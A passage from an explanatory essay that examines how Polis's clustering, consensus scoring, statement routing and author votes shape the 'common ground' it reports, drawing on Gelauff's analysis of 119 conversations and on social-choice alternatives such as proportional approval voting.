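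This reply works only where the meetings take place. When researchers used the score to choose principles for Anthropic's model, there was no discussion between the voting and the finished list. The founders also invite the criticism by calling the voting "deliberation", a word that normally implies weighing reasons together. If they called the top-ranked statements "points of shared agreement", much of the dispute over the word "consensus" would disappear.

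Lukensmeyer's account of Fort Collins, Colorado, suggests that discussion can produce something that voting on separate statements can't. The city had fought for years over 165 acres of public land where a stadium once stood. The council convened 20 residents, chosen by lottery to reflect the population. They spent 30 hours over two weekends hearing from experts and advocates and deliberating with trained facilitators. The group proposed a plan that none of the organised interest groups had put forward, with different parts of the site for recreation, habitat restoration, outdoor learning and cultural events. Voters later backed it over a rival single-use proposal.

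The parts of that plan depend on one another, which is the "substantive connection" that de la Rive Box found lacking in Polis. A Polis participant could have submitted the whole plan as a statement, but would have had to think of it alone and fit it into 140 characters. But the assembly had another advantage besides conversation, because most of its members had no strong opinion about the site beforehand, unlike the taxi and Uber drivers in Taiwan. It also had room for only 20 people, and an ordinary town hall does not reach many more. In Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning*, Doug Gorman, the head of Warren County's government, says that a meeting on the topics of the 2025 conversation would have drawn 23.

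## The view that the software's choices shape the result

Connor doubts that clicking "agree" on the same sentence amounts to consensus. Someone who accepts the clicks as evidence of common ground can still ask how much the software shaped the result. Polis chooses which statement each participant sees next, records some agree votes that nobody cast, and sorts participants into groups, whose levels of agreement it then multiplies together. If other reasonable settings would have put different statements at the top, then what a convener announces as the public's common ground partly reflects the settings.

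*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on this. Lodewijk Gelauff, a researcher affiliated with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, searched the web for mentions of Polis conversations and downloaded the data that conveners had made public. Without duplicates, this came to 271 conversations. Gelauff excluded those with fewer than 100 voters, suspicious votes or no clear voting period, along with a few others, which left 119 conversations and almost 6.9 million votes. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements.

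The 119 conversations are not a random sample, because nobody keeps an index of Polis conversations. DEMDIS, a Slovak organisation, ran 22 of them, and almost a third of the votes came from one conversation that the German left-wing movement Aufstehen ran in 2018.

### How many groups there are

Of the 114 conversations with a recorded number of groups, the software reported two groups in 85 (74.6%), three in 20, four in 6 and five in 3. Journalists, facilitators and researchers often lead with the number of groups, as though it were a fact about the public.

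To test how stable the number of groups is, Gelauff reclustered the final votes from 112 conversations, keeping the software's other settings. The new number matched the reported one in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine. Gelauff claims that the same votes can support a different number, but does not claim that the new numbers are more accurate.

The mismatch arises because each update of the live map starts from the axes and group centres of the previous update. K-means can produce different groups when it starts from different centres, so early votes can keep influencing the groups long after later votes outnumber them. A statement can also affect updates before a moderator removes it.

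For the same reason, nobody can rebuild the exact groups from the exported data. The export contains the final state of each conversation but not the earlier states or the times at which the software computed them. Gelauff tried to recover the reported groups and failed. The main obstacle is this missing history rather than chance. When Gelauff ran the calculation six times from different random starting points, the results were identical in 97.8% of 180 conversations.

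The software also can't return a single group, because the silhouette coefficient compares each person's own group with a neighbouring one. In a crowd with only mild differences of opinion, a statement can therefore score well "across the groups" just because most people agree with it, which an ordinary count would have shown. A convener who claims to have bridged a divide should first show that there was one, for instance with statements that the groups seriously disputed. The upper limit of five groups may matter too, since 12 of Gelauff's recalculated conversations reached it.

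### How regrouping can reverse the ranking

The groups matter so much because the group-informed consensus score has one factor for each of them. Take statement Y from the earlier example, with 72% agreement in one group and 70% in the other, and a new statement Z, with 70% and 75%. If we ignore the small additions to the vote counts, Z scores 0.525 and beats Y at 0.504. Now suppose that the software splits the first group into equal halves, which feel the same about Y but very differently about Z:

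| | First half of group 1 | Second half of group 1 | Group 2 | Score with two groups | Score with three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement Y | 72% | 72% | 70% | 0.504 | 0.36 |
| Statement Z | 100% | 40% | 75% | 0.525 | 0.30 |

Y now ranks first, although nobody has changed a vote. The formula can't show whether the two halves are real camps or an arbitrary split. If they are real camps, Z ranked as common ground with two groups even though most of one camp had not accepted it. If the split is arbitrary, Z scores lower with three groups only because of where the line happened to fall.

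Y's score also fell, from 0.504 to 0.36, only because the product gained another factor below 1, so scores from conversations with different numbers of groups are not comparable. Taking the square root of a score for two groups and the cube root of a score for three would fix this, giving Y 0.71 both times, but Z would still drop from first place to second.

The Computational Democracy Project admits this dependence in its documentation and adds that developers should therefore think carefully about the clustering method. The danger is greatest for statements with moderately high support, like Y and Z. Statements with overwhelming support are much safer, because the few people who don't agree can't lower agreement much in any sizeable group, however the software divides people. The Uber statements that won almost universal approval would still have high agreement in every sizeable group under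 most regroupings.

### Which statements people get to see

People can vote only on what they see. In open-ended conversations, where conveners keep letting in new statements, Gelauff estimates that the median participant voted on 15% of the statements available. Statement routing helps to determine which ones. The software gives each statement a priority, and the statement's chance of coming up next is its share of the total priority of the statements still open to that participant:

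priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

S is the number of votes on the statement so far, including passes, and A and P are the numbers of agrees and passes. The estimated chance of an agree is a = (A + 1)/(S + 2), and the estimated chance of a pass is p = (P + 1)/(S + 2).

The term a gives more weight to statements that people agree with, and 1 − p gives less to those they pass on. E, the statement's extremity, is how far from the centre of the map someone would be placed if they agreed with that statement and voted on nothing else. It is large for statements that split the voters, because votes on these reveal the most about who belongs in which group. The last term boosts new statements, starting at 9, dropping to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten, and then approaching 1. Squaring the product widens these differences. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*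 describes the same aims in plain language, saying that the software favours statements that predict where people fall on the map, seem likely to foster consensus, or are new.

The formula has no separate term for disagreement, so it favours statements that people agree with. After ten votes, a is 11/12 for a statement that everyone accepted and 1/12 for one that everyone rejected. The ratio between them is 11, or 121 after squaring. After 30 votes, the squared ratio is 961. These figures assume that both statements have the same extremity, which is realistic here because a statement on which everyone votes alike has no influence on the axes. For divisive statements, a higher E can partly make up for a lower a. A statement with five agrees and five disagrees scores the same as one that all ten voters accepted if its 1 + E is about 1.8 times as large.

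The lean does not directly raise a statement's consensus score, which depends on the proportion of voters who agree, not on how many people voted. It is more likely to make statements that start badly appear less often. If the first ten voters happen to come from one camp and reject a statement, people who might have accepted it will rarely see it, and Polis may miss some common ground. Regularly seeing agreeable statements could also make participants think the public is more united than it is. A statement's priority never reaches zero, so any accepted statement might appear at any time, as The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* states. The stated purpose is "to ensure an even spread of votes", but odds of 121 to 1 are far from even.

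Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug switched this weighting off and gave every statement the same priority. The lean therefore can't explain agreement that conveners found on the affected software. It also can't explain agreement in the Uber conversation, because Polis did not weight statements by priority until January 2018. But the bug makes it harder to compare conversations from different years, and conveners who explained the routing to participants during those sixteen months would have unknowingly misinformed them. Gelauff sees the bug as a natural experiment, if someone can establish which conversations it affected.

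### Why agreement is the normal result

When someone submits a statement, Polis records an agree vote in the author's name, and the author never gets to vote on it. Gelauff tested the assumption that authors agree with their own statements by predicting their views from their earlier votes. If people who voted like the author on earlier statements tended to reject the new one, the method predicted that the author would too. It gave a usable prediction for 6,980 statements and predicted disagreement for 18.5% of them.

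Those are predictions, and an author may hold an unusual mix of views. Still, someone could well submit a statement to find out what others think of it. The automatic vote has little effect once a statement has 80 votes, but before anyone else has voted, it raises the estimate in the author's group from 1/2 to 2/3. A convener can remove these votes before looking for common ground.

A bigger problem for such claims is that Polis participants agree with most statements. Gelauff found that 81.7% of the 21,432 statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. A convener who reports this result for a statement is therefore reporting the usual outcome. Common ground counts as a discovery only if agreement leads by a wide margin in every group, preferably on an issue that was already in dispute.

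Routing is probably not the main cause. If routing were filtering out unpopular statements, the share with more agreement should rise steeply among statements with many votes. It rises only from 80.2% for statements with at least one vote to 83.6% for those with at least fifty.

Conveners don't seem to be creating the agreement through their own statements either. Most voters agreed with 70.1% of the seed statements that conveners wrote before opening a conversation, compared with 84.2% of the statements that participants wrote. The insurance statement that a moderator entered before the Uber vote opened may have been well chosen, but seed statements in general win majority agreement less often.

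Moderation is another possible cause. Small and colleagues concede that it can introduce bias and that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators". Gelauff's evidence is mildly reassuring. Statements that moderators removed after at least ten votes had drawn 9.3 percentage points less agreement than similar statements in the same conversation. Most of that gap came from passes, and the difference in disagreement was not statistically significant. This suggests that moderators were mainly removing statements that people found unclear or irrelevant. The comparison does not cover statements that moderators rejected before anyone could vote on them.

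### Choosing statements that represent everyone

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, questions each step Polis takes to form groups. Filling the gaps in the vote matrix attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. PCA was not designed for data that can take only a couple of values. K-means can put people in a group whose centre is far from their position. Two Dutch provinces funded the work as part of PolisNL, a Dutch version of Polis. One remedy would be a clustering method with a fairness requirement. Another would be to drop the groups and select a fixed number of statements that together represent all the participants.

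The second idea comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) treat choosing statements as electing a committee, with the statements as candidates and agree votes as approvals. Suppose that 510 of 1,000 participants agree only with one set of ten statements, and the other 490 agree only with a different set of ten. The ten most popular statements would all come from the first set, and almost half the participants would agree with none of them.

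A condition called justified representation rules this out. With n participants and a list of k statements, any group of at least n/k people who all agree with some statement must include at least one person who agrees with something on the list. In the example, n/k is 100, so a list fails if none of the 490 agree with anything on it.

Proportional approval voting is one rule that meets the condition. Each participant adds 1 point to a list's total for the first statement on it that they agree with, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on, and the list with the highest total wins. In the example, once the larger camp has five statements and the smaller has four, a sixth for the larger camp would add 510/6 = 85 points, while a fifth for the smaller would add 490/5 = 98, so the winning list has five from each. Grossi also describes a rule that counts only how many participants agree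 with at least one statement on the list. Under that rule, one statement from each camp would be enough.

Polis's ranking would score every statement in the example close to zero, because each has almost no support in one camp. An official would rightly conclude that the camps had found no common ground. A fair list has a different purpose and is meant to show the official what each camp wants, even if the other camp rejects all of it. Halpern and colleagues removed much of the common ground before their own test by dropping every statement that more than 60% of participants approved, because nearly universal statements make fair representation too easy to achieve.

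In the data that remained from 13 Polis datasets, a list of the most-approved statements missed the researchers' fairness benchmark in 38% of cases. The benchmark is strict, since a list can miss it and still be fair. The researchers also had to predict votes that participants never cast. They did not test the group-informed consensus score, though they point out that Polis's use of groups gives no rigorous guarantee of representation.

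The software's choices would still shape the result under their method. The method has to control which statements people see so that it can show promising ones to more people, and its guarantee doesn't cover late statements that too few people vote on. Someone also has to choose the list's length and the rule for scoring it. The advantage is that the designers state what fairness means, so others can check whether a list achieves it.

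For a master's thesis at MIT, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, Venkat (2024) ran a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample, comparing Polis's group-based summary with one inspired by social choice theory and another based on abstract argumentation. Participants consistently felt that the social choice summary represented their concerns better than Polis's did. The argumentation summary tries to avoid statements that contradict each other within the same point of view. Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues propose a method that uses argumentation in this way in *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*.

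This is good evidence against using Polis's summary to represent what everybody thinks, but weaker evidence against using Polis to find common ground, because a rule designed to give each participant something to agree with ought to win when people judge how well a summary represents them. Venkat adds that the social choice method needs more theoretical work before it is fully ready for real use.

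### What conveners can check for themselves

Critics know about the routing lean and the bug because Polis publishes its code, which Gelauff calls "a blessing". Small, Megill and their colleagues had also described many of the weaknesses themselves in 2021. They called the routing "somewhat ad hoc and heuristic" and said that the boost for new statements should probably depend on how many statements there are. They explained that routing tends to show divisive statements first, so the correction for people who cast few votes can push them too far from the centre. They added that nobody had studied how seeing the map affects voting.

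They also concede that the order of arrival matters, because early participants miss later statements unless they come back. In Gelauff's data, only about 8.5% of participants demonstrably returned for a second session. Acknowledging such limits in a paper does little to inform an official who sees only the finished report.

Conveners can address this by analysing the votes again. Gelauff advises doing so once voting has closed, when they have all the data and can decide what they want to learn from it. They could check, for example, whether the same statements still rank highest when participants are divided into three, four or five groups. They would need to leave out votes on rejected statements, which the export still includes, and check how votes are coded, since an agree is −1 in the database but +1 in the export.

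A new analysis also gives the convener new choices, and they could pick whichever grouping produces the list they like best. Publishing the method before the vote opens would guard against that. No new analysis can confirm which groups participants saw on their screens, because the exports rarely include timestamps. Gelauff wants platforms to log what each participant saw, the probabilities behind it and the settings at the time.
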